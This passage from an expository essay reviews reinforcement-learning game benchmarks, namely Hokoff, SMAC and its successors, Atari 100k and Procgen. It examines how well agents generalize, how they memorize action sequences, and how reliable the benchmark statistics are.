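*Hokoff* is a collection of recorded matches for offline reinforcement learning, like the StarCraft II recordings in *AlphaStar Unplugged*. Most of its data sets contain 1,000 matches, which is very roughly 270 hours of play, judging by the length of matches in Arena. A keen human player might well play that much. However, trained agents played the recorded matches, so the learners benefit from much more practice than the recordings contain.

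Some of the data sets contain only default heroes, and others mix several. In one-against-one matches, the default is the marksman Luban, and the mixed set adds four more marksmen. In three-against-three matches, the mixed set has two heroes for each of three roles. Qu and colleagues report how often the agent that produced the recordings won with each selection of heroes. These win rates give some idea of how hard each test was, though the agent may have played some heroes better than others.

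The next table shows the results for plain imitation of the recorded actions.

| Test | Agent that produced the recordings | Imitator trained on default heroes | Imitator trained on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one, default heroes | 50% | 33% | |
| One against one, new hero for the agent | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| One against one, new hero for the opponent | 77% | 58% | 59% |
| Three against three, default heroes | 50% | 48% | |
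| Three against three, new heroes for the agent | 74% | 17% | 57% |
| Three against three, new heroes for the opponent | 26% | 21% | 9% |

New opponents lowered the imitator's performance only slightly once we allow for their strength. The raw win rates are misleading because they don't make this adjustment. In one-against-one matches, the imitator wins 58% of the time against new opponents and 33% against the familiar one, because the new opponents are easier for Luban to beat. In three-against-three matches the new opponents are harder, and its win rate falls from 48% to 21%. In both cases, though, it wins about four-fifths as often as the agent that produced the recordings.

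When the imitator itself has to play a new hero, however, it wins only about a quarter as often as the original agent in both modes. This is true even among marksmen, who all fight from a distance and play in broadly similar ways. These results match Arena's for new heroes but not for new opponents, against whom Arena's Diaochan agent did very badly. One likely reason for the difference is that Arena's 20 heroes vary much more than *Hokoff*'s five.

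Training on mixed heroes helped less than Qu and colleagues suggest. The substantial improvement they describe appeared for teams playing new heroes in three-against-three matches, where the imitator's win rate rose from 17% to 57%, but one-against-one results barely changed. In three-against-three matches against varied opponents, training on those opponents lowered the imitator's win rate from 21% to 9%, and more sophisticated learning methods showed a similar fall. The 1,000 matches were spread over more situations, so the agents may have had too little data on each.

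*Hokoff* also tests agents on opponents of unfamiliar strength. In one case, agents learned by imitating recordings of a strong agent, level 5 on the ladder, mostly beating weaker opponents. They were then tested against another level-5 agent and won 4% of matches, compared with 13% for imitators that had learned from evenly matched games. This suggests that agents learn little about playing strong opponents from recordings of easy wins.

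### Is a new hero a new task?

Wei and colleagues compare playing a different hero to playing a different game. If they are right, an agent that masters 40 heroes has mastered something like 40 games, and Tencent's result would be considerable evidence of generality.

In many games that researchers use, an action means the same thing throughout, but in Honor of Kings the meaning of most buttons depends on the hero. Some heroes heal, some set traps, and some can only do damage up close. The zeros in Arena show that a network can play one hero well and be useless with another.

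But most of the game stays the same. Every hero has the same aim, moves around the same map, collects gold from the same soldiers and has to destroy the same towers. A person who switches heroes has to learn a few new abilities but can reuse the rest of what they know. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. Once we have a program that describes the game, naming one of its 400 tasks takes about 8.6 more bits, because 2^8.6 ≈ 400. Each task therefore has about 1/400 of the game's weight, and all 400 together count for about as much as one game.

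Chollet's concept of generalization difficulty suggests that a new hero is harder than a new map but easier than a new game. An ideal program would need new instructions for the hero's abilities but could keep its instructions for the map, the economy and the towers.

On this view, the failures in Arena are more informative than a success would have been. If an agent can't apply what it knows about towers and soldiers because its hero has changed, it is unlikely to apply that knowledge in another game. A success would have left open whether it could.

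Arena and *Hokoff* both test the agent immediately, with its network fixed, so neither measures how quickly it learns a new hero, which is what Chollet asked for. A Diaochan agent that scored zero with Shangguanwaner might still reach 90% after a tenth of the practice that an untrained network needs. An experiment to test this would be fairly easy to run, because the environment is public and the training would take only a few hours.

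### Competitions and smaller tests

Tencent also uses the game for student competitions. Its article *Why Honor of Kings is the Ideal Competition Arena* (2022) describes one that ended in April 2022, in which a team from Tsinghua University beat 19 others after five months of work. Tencent provides the computing power, which most university laboratories couldn't afford. Will Yang, the general manager of Tencent AI Lab, argues in the article that game environments can produce "more general AI tools" for fields such as education and medicine.

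The winners' account shows how much of the work people do. At first they couldn't get the game environment running. Later their model sometimes collapsed during training, and they had to start again. They credit their success to small adjustments to the algorithm, automated testing and a good division of labor. These lessons may well help the students build other systems, but that would reflect the students' general skills rather than those of the agents, which they trained for Honor of Kings.

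*MOBA-VL* (2026) presents a model that watches matches and comments on them. The paper combines this model with an existing game-playing model, trains the pair further on the early part of matches, and tests it by having it control the hero Daji against the game's bots. The combined model averaged 45.5 points on six criteria, compared with 37.2 for the game-playing model alone. Knowledge from commentary may have helped it play, but a test with one hero doesn't show how well it would play another.

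*Mini Honor of Kings* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the game to a single fight that runs on a personal computer. Five heroes have a limited time to do as much damage as possible to a dragon, with no opposing team. Each hero's controller receives only six numbers, which give the position and health of the hero and the dragon.

Liu and colleagues trained six standard learning methods in seven versions of this fight, with different hero levels, abilities and equipment. A simple hand-written rule beat all six methods in every version. The best learned team did 94% as much damage as the rule in one version, but only 34% in another where the heroes were at the lowest level and had no special abilities. In one experiment, the support hero Zhuang Zhou kept his distance and did no damage while the other four fought. All five shared one reward, based on the dragon's lost health, so he received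 the same reward as his teammates.

The heroes' six input numbers don't include their teammates' positions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such simple inputs may have held the learners back. Each method also had only 10,000 short fights to learn from. Still, a person could probably write down the winning rule after watching a few of them. Researchers could easily test transfer with the environment's editor, which can change the heroes, their levels and the dragon's behavior. In these experiments, though, Liu and colleagues trained and tested each team on the same version of the fight.

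## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and its redesign

Like *Mini Honor of Kings*, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests teamwork in a reduced version of a complex game. Its agents fight small, short StarCraft II battles without the bases and economy of the full game. SMAC became perhaps the most popular test of cooperative reinforcement learning, and scores rose until many methods won nearly every battle. Researchers then found that on many of its maps, agents could win with almost no information about the battlefield.

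### Fourteen small battles

In 2019, most papers on cooperating agents used their own small test problems, which made methods hard to compare. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) provided a shared set of 14 battles, free training software and rules for reporting results.

AlphaStar directed its whole army with one network. In SMAC, each unit is a separate agent that sees only the units within a circle around it, so it can't tell a teammate outside it from a dead one. At each step, it moves in one of four directions, attacks a particular enemy within range, or stops. The team wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out. All the agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory.

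The agents train together, and during training the algorithm can use information about the whole map, which the simulator readily provides. In the test, each agent acts only on its own observations, as a robot with a poor radio link would.

QMIX, one of the strongest methods on SMAC, shows how this works. Each agent i uses its own observations to estimate a value Qᵢ for each action it could take. A second network, which sees the whole map, combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's future reward:

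Q(team) = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ), where f never falls when one of the Qᵢ rises

Training adjusts both parts so that Q(team) matches the rewards the team goes on to collect. Because of the restriction on f, the team gets its best combination of actions if each agent picks its own highest-valued action. The agents therefore don't need the second network, or its view of the map, after training.

At first SMAC looked demanding. Samvelyan and colleagues tried a simple rule in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies, then the next. Even with unlimited sight, teams following this rule never won on nine of the 14 maps. Some maps require a particular tactic. In "corridor", six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings can't surround them. In "3s_vs_5z", three Stalkers have to keep retreating and shooting, which players call kiting, so that five Zealots, which fight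 at close range, can't catch them. QMIX won at most 3% of battles on the three hardest maps, and Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that the agents weren't exploring enough to find a way to win.

By 2022 SMAC was close to saturation, so researchers could no longer use it to tell which new method was better. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reported more than 600 citations of SMAC and near-perfect win rates on most maps. Some methods did very well even though each agent learned independently, without information about the whole map.

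### The open-loop test

Ellis and colleagues also suspected a deeper problem, so they trained agents that received only the current time step and their own identity number. Such an *open-loop policy* can't respond to anything that happens and can only learn which actions to take at each step. The training algorithm could still use the whole map to judge those actions.

They first used MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and then tried QMIX on the maps that MAPPO hadn't completely solved this way. The table shows their results beside the scores from 2019.

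| Map | Agents against enemies | QMIX, 2019 | Simple rule, 2019 | Best open-loop policy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 against 5 | 99% | 90% | As good as a normal policy |
| 3s5z | 8 against 8 | 97% | 42% | As good as a normal policy |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 against 30 | 49% | 0% | Wins often, but less than a normal policy |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 against 64 | 58% | 0% | Good |
| MMM2 | 10 against 12 | 69% | 0% | Good |
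| 5m_vs_6m | 5 against 6 | 70% | 0% | No good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 against 9 | 2% | 0% | No good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 against 8 | 3% | 0% | No good policy |
| corridor | 6 against 24 | 1% | 0% | No good policy |

Open-loop policies did worse than normal ones overall. But on four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, MAPPO's open-loop and normal policies performed indistinguishably, and at least one of the two algorithms found a good open-loop policy on all but four maps. Three of those four were the maps on which nearly every method had failed in 2019. The algorithms may therefore have failed there because a winning sequence of actions is hard to find, not because agents have to watch the enemy.

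A small hypothetical battle shows why a list can be enough. Two soldiers fight two enemies. Each soldier's shot removes one point of health, and the soldiers can survive for five steps. Enemy 1 has 4 points of health and enemy 2 has 6. Both soldiers can follow this list:

- Steps 1 and 2: shoot enemy 1.
- Steps 3, 4 and 5: shoot enemy 2.

Together the soldiers remove two points per step, so enemy 1 dies at step 2 and enemy 2 at step 5. If every battle starts this way and involves no chance, the same actions always lead to the same situation. The soldiers then always win by following the list, and they only need to know which step they are on, because observing the battle would give them no further information.

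Now suppose the two enemies swap health. After two steps, enemy 1 still has 2 points left, but the soldiers switch targets anyway. They kill enemy 2 at step 4, waste step 5 shooting it again, and lose. Soldiers who keep shooting each target until it dies would win both battles.

The open-loop agents in Ellis and colleagues' test still had some information about the state of the game. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions currently allowed, which includes attacks only on enemies within range, and the open-loop agents kept this list. In the example, a soldier who always preferred enemy 1 would switch targets at the right moment because attacking enemy 1 would no longer be on the list. So the test probably overstates how much an agent can achieve with only a clock. But the list can't fully explain the agents' success on SMAC, because open-loop agents also had it on the redesigned benchmark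 described below and failed on every map.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues recorded 8,192 battles with each trained QMIX team, then trained another network to predict the team values, Q(team), with all observations hidden. Its typical error was below 12% of the average value on every map tested except 5m_vs_6m. Values on that map were harder to predict even with nothing hidden, when the error was 14%.

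This is weaker evidence than the open-loop policies. A team that nearly always wins collects its rewards on a fairly regular schedule, so elapsed time is a good predictor of how much reward is left. But the choice between two actions may depend on a difference of a few percent, which an error of 12% would hide.

### What the rising scores measured

The two tests show that scores on SMAC could rise for years without agents needing to react much to the game. Many ordinary agents may still have used what they saw, but on much of SMAC, a high score didn't show whether an agent was responding to the battle or had memorized it.

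One defence of SMAC is that its battles still required coordinated sequences of actions that are hard to discover, which Ellis and colleagues accept may be true. On 5m_vs_6m, each marine has 12 possible actions (four moves, six attacks, stopping, and doing nothing once dead), so five marines acting for 30 steps have up to 12^150, or about 10^162, possible sequences. Only some are legal, but random search would still be hopeless. To find a winning sequence, a method has to work out which of many actions by several agents led to the shared reward. The simple rule's failure on nine maps also suggests that the winning sequences weren't obvious.

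This reply is a convincing defense of the learning methods, which did get better at a difficult kind of search. But it doesn't support the claim that the trained agents are general, because an agent that has found one excellent list of actions is like Chollet's table of stored moves.

The tests may be more at fault than the learners. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment outside StarCraft in which four agents were rewarded for predicting one another's actions. Agents without observations scored about 9, close to the 10 scored by the best agents with observations, because the team had settled on habits that were easy to predict. When the researchers replaced two teammates with unfamiliar agents that followed fixed patterns, every kind of agent scored below 5. But when agents trained from the start with partners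 whose patterns began at a random point, those with memory learned to observe their partners and predict their actions. The same method taught agents to ignore or use their observations depending on what the task required.

### SMACv2: random teams and hidden enemies

SMACv2, a redesign by Ellis and colleagues, changes the battle every time so that agents can't rely on a memorized list of actions. The game draws each unit at random from three types, so a team of five has 3^5 = 243 possible line-ups and a team of 20 has about 3.5 billion. Start positions are also random. The armies may mirror each other across the map, or the enemy may surround the agents. Units also see and shoot roughly as far as they do in StarCraft II, whereas the original SMAC gave them all the same ranges.

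A separate version limits which agents can see each enemy. In the original, agents saw so far and stood so close together that they had little to learn from one another. In this version, the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each of the other agents has probability p of being able to see that enemy too, decided once for the rest of the battle. Ellis and colleagues recommend p = 0, so that only the first agent ever sees it. They also remove the list of allowed actions because it would reveal hidden enemies within range. The agents can't send messages, so they have to infer what their teammates know from how they behave.

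Ellis and colleagues trained the leading algorithms for ten million steps on each map. QMIX and MAPPO, which had done well on the original benchmark, won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when they were outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. The open-loop policy didn't learn to play well on any map. With the hidden-enemy rule, the agents came close to solving several maps at p = 1, where every agent can see every enemy in range, but struggled at p = 0 and did little better at p = 0.5.

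Results on the prediction test also improved. Hiding all the observations raised the error by at least 12 percentage points on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7 on the original maps.

SMACv2 tests generalization to new battles, much as procedurally generated levels do for single agents. But the training and test battles come from the same random process, with the same unit types and the same kind of opponent, so SMACv2 tests only what Chollet calls local generalization. This is an improvement on testing with a fixed battle, but much less demanding than testing on a new game.

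Later work suggests that SMACv2 has stayed difficult. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that recent attempts with learning algorithms confirm its complexity. By 2026, researchers were often using both versions, as in *DLM* (2026), which trains a language model to make decisions from recorded play.

It is unclear whether the redesign increased the need for teamwork. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) used simplified remakes of nine original maps and three SMACv2-style maps to test whether one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate had observed. It did on six of the nine old maps and two of the three new ones, the same proportion. They conclude that the redesign may not have widened the information gap between teammates as intended.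 Three maps are too few to settle this, and the remakes didn't include the hidden-enemy rule, which addresses the problem most directly.

Tessera and colleagues also found that memory helped on all 12 maps. This may be partly because even the old maps required agents to keep track of the battle. But a network with memory can also count steps, and on a map with a fixed start, the count alone may be enough.

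### Opponents that follow a script

SMACv2 changed the armies but kept the enemy's simple behavior. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the game's built-in opponent controlled the enemy at its "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter copy of the benchmark, reports that changing the difficulty level on three maps left the results identical to at least ten decimal places. After removing the computer player, the researchers were reasonably certain that it never gave any orders. The enemy units follow one command stored in the map file to walk toward a certain point, usually where the agents start, and attack whatever they meet.

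Agents learned to exploit this. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that hide at first on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The enemy units reach their destination, find nobody and get stuck, and the agents then kill them one by one. QMIX had won only 2% of battles on this map in 2019, so some of the later progress came from finding a flaw in the script.

Deng and colleagues also tested how much the opponent's habits matter. On 10m_vs_11m, they trained QMIX and MAPPO against enemies that always shot the nearest agent, and separately against enemies that always shot the weakest. Both algorithms won nearly every battle in either case. When the enemy picked one of the two habits at random before each battle, win rates after the same two million steps were only 37% for QMIX and 39% for MAPPO. A wounded marine should retreat from enemies that shoot the nearest agent but step forward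 as bait for enemies that shoot the weakest, so the agents have to work out which kind of enemy they are facing in time to respond.

The SMAC-Hard benchmark gives each map several opponent scripts, written with the help of language models, and picks one at random for each battle. In a held-out test, agents train against the original opponent and then face the new ones without further training. On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms tested this way won a battle.

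Agents that trained against the new opponents often did well, which suggests that these opponents are not simply stronger. The next table shows QMIX's win rates against them after ten million steps of each kind of training.

| Map | Trained against the new opponents | Trained against the original opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 3m (three marines against three) | 99% | 1% |
| MMM (ten mixed units against ten) | 99% | 0% |
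| 10m_vs_11m | 68% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34% | 53% |

On the first three maps, the new opponents were beatable, but skill at beating the old one barely helped against them. The kiting map is the exception, because an agent can beat its five Zealots only by shooting and retreating with some precision, which also works against Zealots that behave differently. On the easier 3s_vs_3z map, where reckless attacks are enough to beat the original opponent, QMIX's win rate on the held-out test was only 34%. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents need varied opponents to learn robust skills. Their results also suggest that agents can learn a robust skill from a single opponent if there is no easier way to win.

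### Opponents that learn

Hand-written scripts can't cover everything an opponent might do. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the StarCraft II Battle Arena, where learning algorithms control both armies. In its paired mode, two algorithms train against each other and keep adapting. In its mixed mode, one algorithm trains against a changing selection from nine fixed opponents. These are the original script and eight teams, each trained with a different algorithm.

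Li and colleagues tested the same eight algorithms in both modes. In paired mode, results kept fluctuating as each side adapted to the other, and no algorithm was best on all seven maps with equal armies. The algorithm DOP did best overall and averaged a win rate of about 80% in mixed mode. But no algorithm won more than half its mixed-mode battles on the 5m_vs_6m map.

Earlier scores on that map depended heavily on a weak opponent. In 2019, QMIX won 70% of its battles there with five marines against six. In paired mode, Li and colleagues gave the six marines to COMA, the weakest algorithm in their other tests, and let each of the eight algorithms command the five. Almost all of them failed, including DOP. Outnumbered agents had been winning because the scripted opponent wasted its numerical advantage, which even a weak learning algorithm could use.

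Training against learning opponents also made agents more robust. Teams from both modes usually beat teams that had trained only against the script, including teams they hadn't faced. This fits the idea behind AlphaStar's league, although the opponents here still came from one family of algorithms and played on the same maps.

One disadvantage of paired scores is that they are relative, like ratings. If every algorithm improves equally, the average win rate doesn't change. Such a test can't become saturated, but it can show whether agents are better than they were last year only if researchers keep some old opponents for comparison.

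### Stratagems instead of unit control

All of these tests are about fighting well once a battle has begun. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the 12 scenarios in *HLSMAC* to test planning and deception instead. The scenarios are based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military and political ruses. The maps are larger, units have more abilities, and a team can often win by destroying a key building.

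One scenario is based on a campaign of 354 BC, in which a general saved the besieged capital of Zhao by attacking the besiegers' capital, in Wei. The agents control seven Zealots far from their base, which 14 enemy units are attacking. The Zealots can't get back in time to save it, and would probably lose a direct fight. But if they approach the enemy's base, the whole enemy force turns back to defend it. The faster enemy units arrive first, so the Zealots can defeat them a few at a time.

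Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning algorithms, and nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario produced no wins. In three scenarios, no algorithm won a battle. The best algorithm, dTAPE, won more than 80% of its battles in five scenarios, including 97% in the siege scenario. Four language models did much worse, winning three of 432 attempts. They rarely carried out a plan even when given one, winning only one of the 144 attempts in which the prompt included the expected solution.

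The successes are hard to interpret too. The RIIT algorithm won up to 93% of battles in one scenario, but recordings showed it wasn't using the intended stratagem. Hong and colleagues therefore added measures such as how often agents use special abilities. In a scenario about trapping enemies behind a gate, a human expert used such abilities twice per game, while the learning algorithms' averages ranged from 0 to 600.

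An agent can also carry out a stratagem without understanding it. In the siege scenario, it only has to discover that walking toward the enemy's base leads to more reward, because the map's programming makes the enemy turn back. Each scenario fixes the units on both sides, as the original SMAC did, so a memorized list of actions could in principle win here too. Random starts and an open-loop test would help show whether dTAPE's 97% reflects a plan that adapts to the enemy or a memorized sequence.

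## Atari and Procgen: limited practice and unseen levels

Most of the agents described so far had no fixed limit on practice and were usually tested on the maps and game versions they had trained on. Two benchmarks built from simpler, single-player games have stricter rules. Atari 100k limits agents to about two hours of practice per game, and Procgen tests them on levels they have never seen.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

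*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced software that lets programs play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It was meant for developing "general, domain-independent agents". The games differ widely, so a method that learns many of them can't depend on knowledge of one particular game. But researchers nearly always train a new network for each game, so the benchmark tests how general the learning method is, not how general the agent is.

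A good score is 30 points in one game and 7,000 in another. To compare them, researchers convert each result to a *human-normalized score*:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than pressing buttons at random, and 1 means it matched the human. The next table shows the calculation for two games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the fixed reference scores, and the agent is *Simulus* (2025).

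| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 148.9 | 5.11 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 687.2 | 0.07 |

The average of the two is 2.59, which sounds far better than human, although the agent can barely play Alien.

The human score in the formula comes from a professional game tester who had about two hours of practice before the evaluation, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023). "Superhuman" on Atari therefore means better than a skilled beginner, which is a much lower standard than the one set by the professionals whom AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played.

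For years, the usual allowance for an agent was 200 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second that is

200,000,000 / 60 ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 926 hours

or more than five weeks of continuous play. Papers compared the scores at the end, so a method that learned a game in ten hours got no credit for its speed. Some agents went well beyond the usual allowance. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. *GDI* (2021) puts its practice at tens of years, and notes that people set world records on Atari games within a few years or even months. Agent57 settled whether reinforcement learning could reach this level on every game, but left open how efficiently it could do so.

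### Two hours of practice

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) presented an agent called SimPLe and tested it under a much tighter limit, which became the Atari 100k benchmark. An agent may take only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit comes to

100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,667 seconds ≈ 1.85 hours

This is a five-hundredth of the old allowance and close to what the human tester had. The comparison still isn't entirely equal, because the tester already knew what a ladder or a bullet was. The 26 games are also a fairly easy selection. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) points out that they don't require advanced exploration or memory.

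*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists SimPLe's median human-normalized score as only 0.13. Two years after SimPLe, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) presented EfficientZero, the first agent whose mean and median scores both beat the human's after two hours of play. The next table compares EfficientZero with three later agents. It includes the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest.

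| Agent | Median | IQM | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.95 | 14 of 26 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.12 | 9 of 26 |
| BBF, 2023 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 2.25 | 12 of 26 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.80 | 14 of 26 |

EfficientZero's three averages come from *MINT* (2026). The other agents' figures come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Published figures for the same agent vary a little. For example, the EfficientZero paper gives a median of 1.16.

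### How agents learned from less play

One source of improvement was a learned model of the game, often called a *world model*. The agent plays for a while, and a network learns from the stored play to predict the next screen and reward, given the recent screens and the chosen action. Once the predictions are good enough, the agent can practice inside the model, and this practice doesn't count toward the limit. SimPLe learned this way, and on nearly all the games it needed less real play than two standard methods to reach the same score. EfficientZero instead uses its model to search through possible continuations before each action, much as a Go program does, and the model predicts a compressed description of the game rather than the full screen.

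Practicing in a model is fair under the rule. Imagined play contains no information about the game beyond what the agent got from its two hours of real play, so under Chollet's definition it shouldn't count as experience.

Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, has no world model. Like DeepMind's 2015 DQN, it learns to estimate the future reward of each action, but it learns far more from each sample. DQN updated its network once every four actions, which would be 25,000 updates in 100,000 actions. BBF makes eight updates per action, or 800,000 in total.

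Simply repeating the same data usually fails, because the network fits its early experience too closely, which makes further learning harder. BBF therefore resets part of its network every 40,000 updates, returning the last layers to random values and moving the earlier ones halfway to random values. The network then relearns from the stored play, which now includes more recent and usually better games. OpenAI found that reusing samples slowed learning in Dota 2, but its algorithm, PPO, is designed for fresh data.

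BBF also has a much larger network, with 15 layers instead of DQN's three and each layer four times the usual width. Schwarzer and colleagues found that size alone did not help, because scores collapsed when they enlarged BBF's predecessor. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that making BBF itself five times as wide also hurt, lowering its IQM from 0.84 to 0.72 with two updates per action. Averaging the estimates of five ordinary BBF networks raised the IQM to 0.96 with about as many parameters as the wide version, but took eight times as much computation as one BBF.

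BBF and EfficientZero are also trained to predict their own future internal representations of the game. This gives the network something to learn from at every step, even when it receives no reward. BBF did substantially worse without this training.

None of this shows that two hours would be enough for a long strategy game. BBF's discount factor rises to 0.997 during training, and the formula that Berner and colleagues used for Dota 2 gives a horizon of

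(4/60) / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 22 seconds

compared with at least three minutes for OpenAI Five. Many Atari games reward an action within seconds, which makes it much easier to learn which actions were good.

### Progress since 2021

Judging by the table, scores have moved little in five years. Chen and colleagues report the highest median and IQM among the 12 methods they compare, but they leave out EfficientZero, whose median was higher, and its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), so their comparison doesn't establish a record. World-model agents without EfficientZero's search have improved more clearly. DreamerV3's median was just under half of human level, while *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reached 0.71 of human level and *Simulus* 0.98.

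The amount of computing required has changed more. EfficientZero needs four GPUs and about 512 processor cores for eight and a half hours per game. BBF needs half a GPU and one processor for ten hours. Atari 100k doesn't count computation, and these methods in effect use more of it so that they need less practice.

Agents still fall short of human level on many individual games. The *optimality gap* measures this by averaging how far an agent's scores fall below 1 (human level), with no credit for scores above 1. In *MINT*'s comparison, BBF's gap is 0.34 and EfficientZero's is 0.37.

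### How few runs and different averages change the ranking

EfficientZero is clearly better than BBF by the median, clearly worse by the mean, and practically tied with it by the IQM. The results differ because the two agents have different strengths and each average weights the scores differently.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how far such comparisons can be trusted. Each *run* trains a new agent from scratch, and results vary between runs because the network's starting values and the agent's early discoveries are partly luck. Most papers on Atari 100k reported three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

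The medians varied so much that estimating them precisely would take about 50 to 100 runs. Small samples also biased the medians, and the size and direction of this bias depended on the algorithm. For SPR, using five runs instead of 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over another algorithm, DrQ(ε).

Some published rankings were probably wrong. Papers had placed OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. CURL also appeared to beat DER, partly because its developers had reported the maximum over several evaluations instead of the final result. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its scores were far higher than those reported for CURL.

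They recommend the IQM because an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting its median, while one extreme game can dominate the mean. On James Bond, for example, two agents had human-normalized scores above 50. The IQM also needs far fewer runs to detect a real improvement. But any average still needs error bars, and without them the lead of about 0.02 that Chen and colleagues have over BBF is too small to mean much.

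This problem is worse for games that are expensive to train on. OpenAI trained its final Dota 2 agent once, and a second agent from scratch, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if training were repeated. One run is enough to show that a particular agent can beat the world champions, but not that one learning method is better than another.

### Procgen

Atari 100k limits practice, but agents still train and are tested on the same levels of the same game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to separate training levels from test levels. Procgen consists of 16 simple Atari-style games, such as collecting a coin at the end of an obstacle course or digging for diamonds. An algorithm generates each level's layout, graphics and object positions. Researchers train an agent on a fixed number of levels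 and test it on others. SMACv2's random battles also vary, but agents train on an endless supply of them, so there is no gap between training and test battles to measure.

In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated the Atari setup by having agents play a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first and moving on when they succeeded. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The experiment shows that a rising score on fixed levels doesn't rule out memorization, though it doesn't prove that Atari agents only memorize.

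In the main experiment, the researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. With small sets, agents did much better on the training levels than on unseen ones in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. A person who has finished a few dozen levels of one of these games would probably have little trouble with a new level of similar difficulty.

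Larger sets of levels often improved scores on the training levels too, even though more levels are harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an accidental curriculum, in which some levels teach skills that help with others. Larger networks also learned faster and did better on new levels, while the small network that researchers often used for Atari almost completely failed to learn.

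Results on unseen levels are still modest. Chen and colleagues trained their agent on 200 levels of each game at the easy setting and report a mean score of 0.40, against 0.33 for the PPO agent from 2019, on a scale where 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest possible scores. The agent improved most in games with frequent rewards, while games that need long-range planning, such as Maze and Heist, remained difficult. The agent trained for 25 million steps per game, 250 times the Atari 100k limit. Chen and colleagues compare it only with PPO, although several later methods reportedly beat PPO. Some of those reported gains are uncertain too. UCB-DrAC's developers claimed an improvement, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it has only a 40–50% chance of beating its rival PLR on a randomly chosen game.

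Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that the seemingly minor choice of how the agent picks actions during the test can change the result completely. A trained network gives each action a probability, and the agent can either draw an action according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. The table shows average scores on unseen levels after eight million steps of training.

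| Game | Random button presses | Drawing from the probabilities | Always the most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

The same Miner networks look either five times as good as random play or worse than it, depending on how they choose actions. This is possibly because an agent that always takes the most likely action can get stuck repeating a mistake, while a little randomness would free it. In Fruitbot, taking the most likely action worked better, so no simple correction works for every game. Keshari also checked the published code of 12 earlier projects. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and nine of those never explicitly set how the agents would choose actions.

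Heist shows why the gap between training and unseen scores can mislead on its own. After eight million steps, the agents did no better than random play on unseen levels. More training raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the random score, but made no difference on unseen ones. The gap grew only because the agents had learned the training levels.

### General methods or tuning to 26 games?

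The two-hour limit applies to each agent, but researchers can train thousands of agents on the same 26 games and keep whatever settings work best. In Chollet's terms, this turns experience into priors, and the score doesn't account for that experience.

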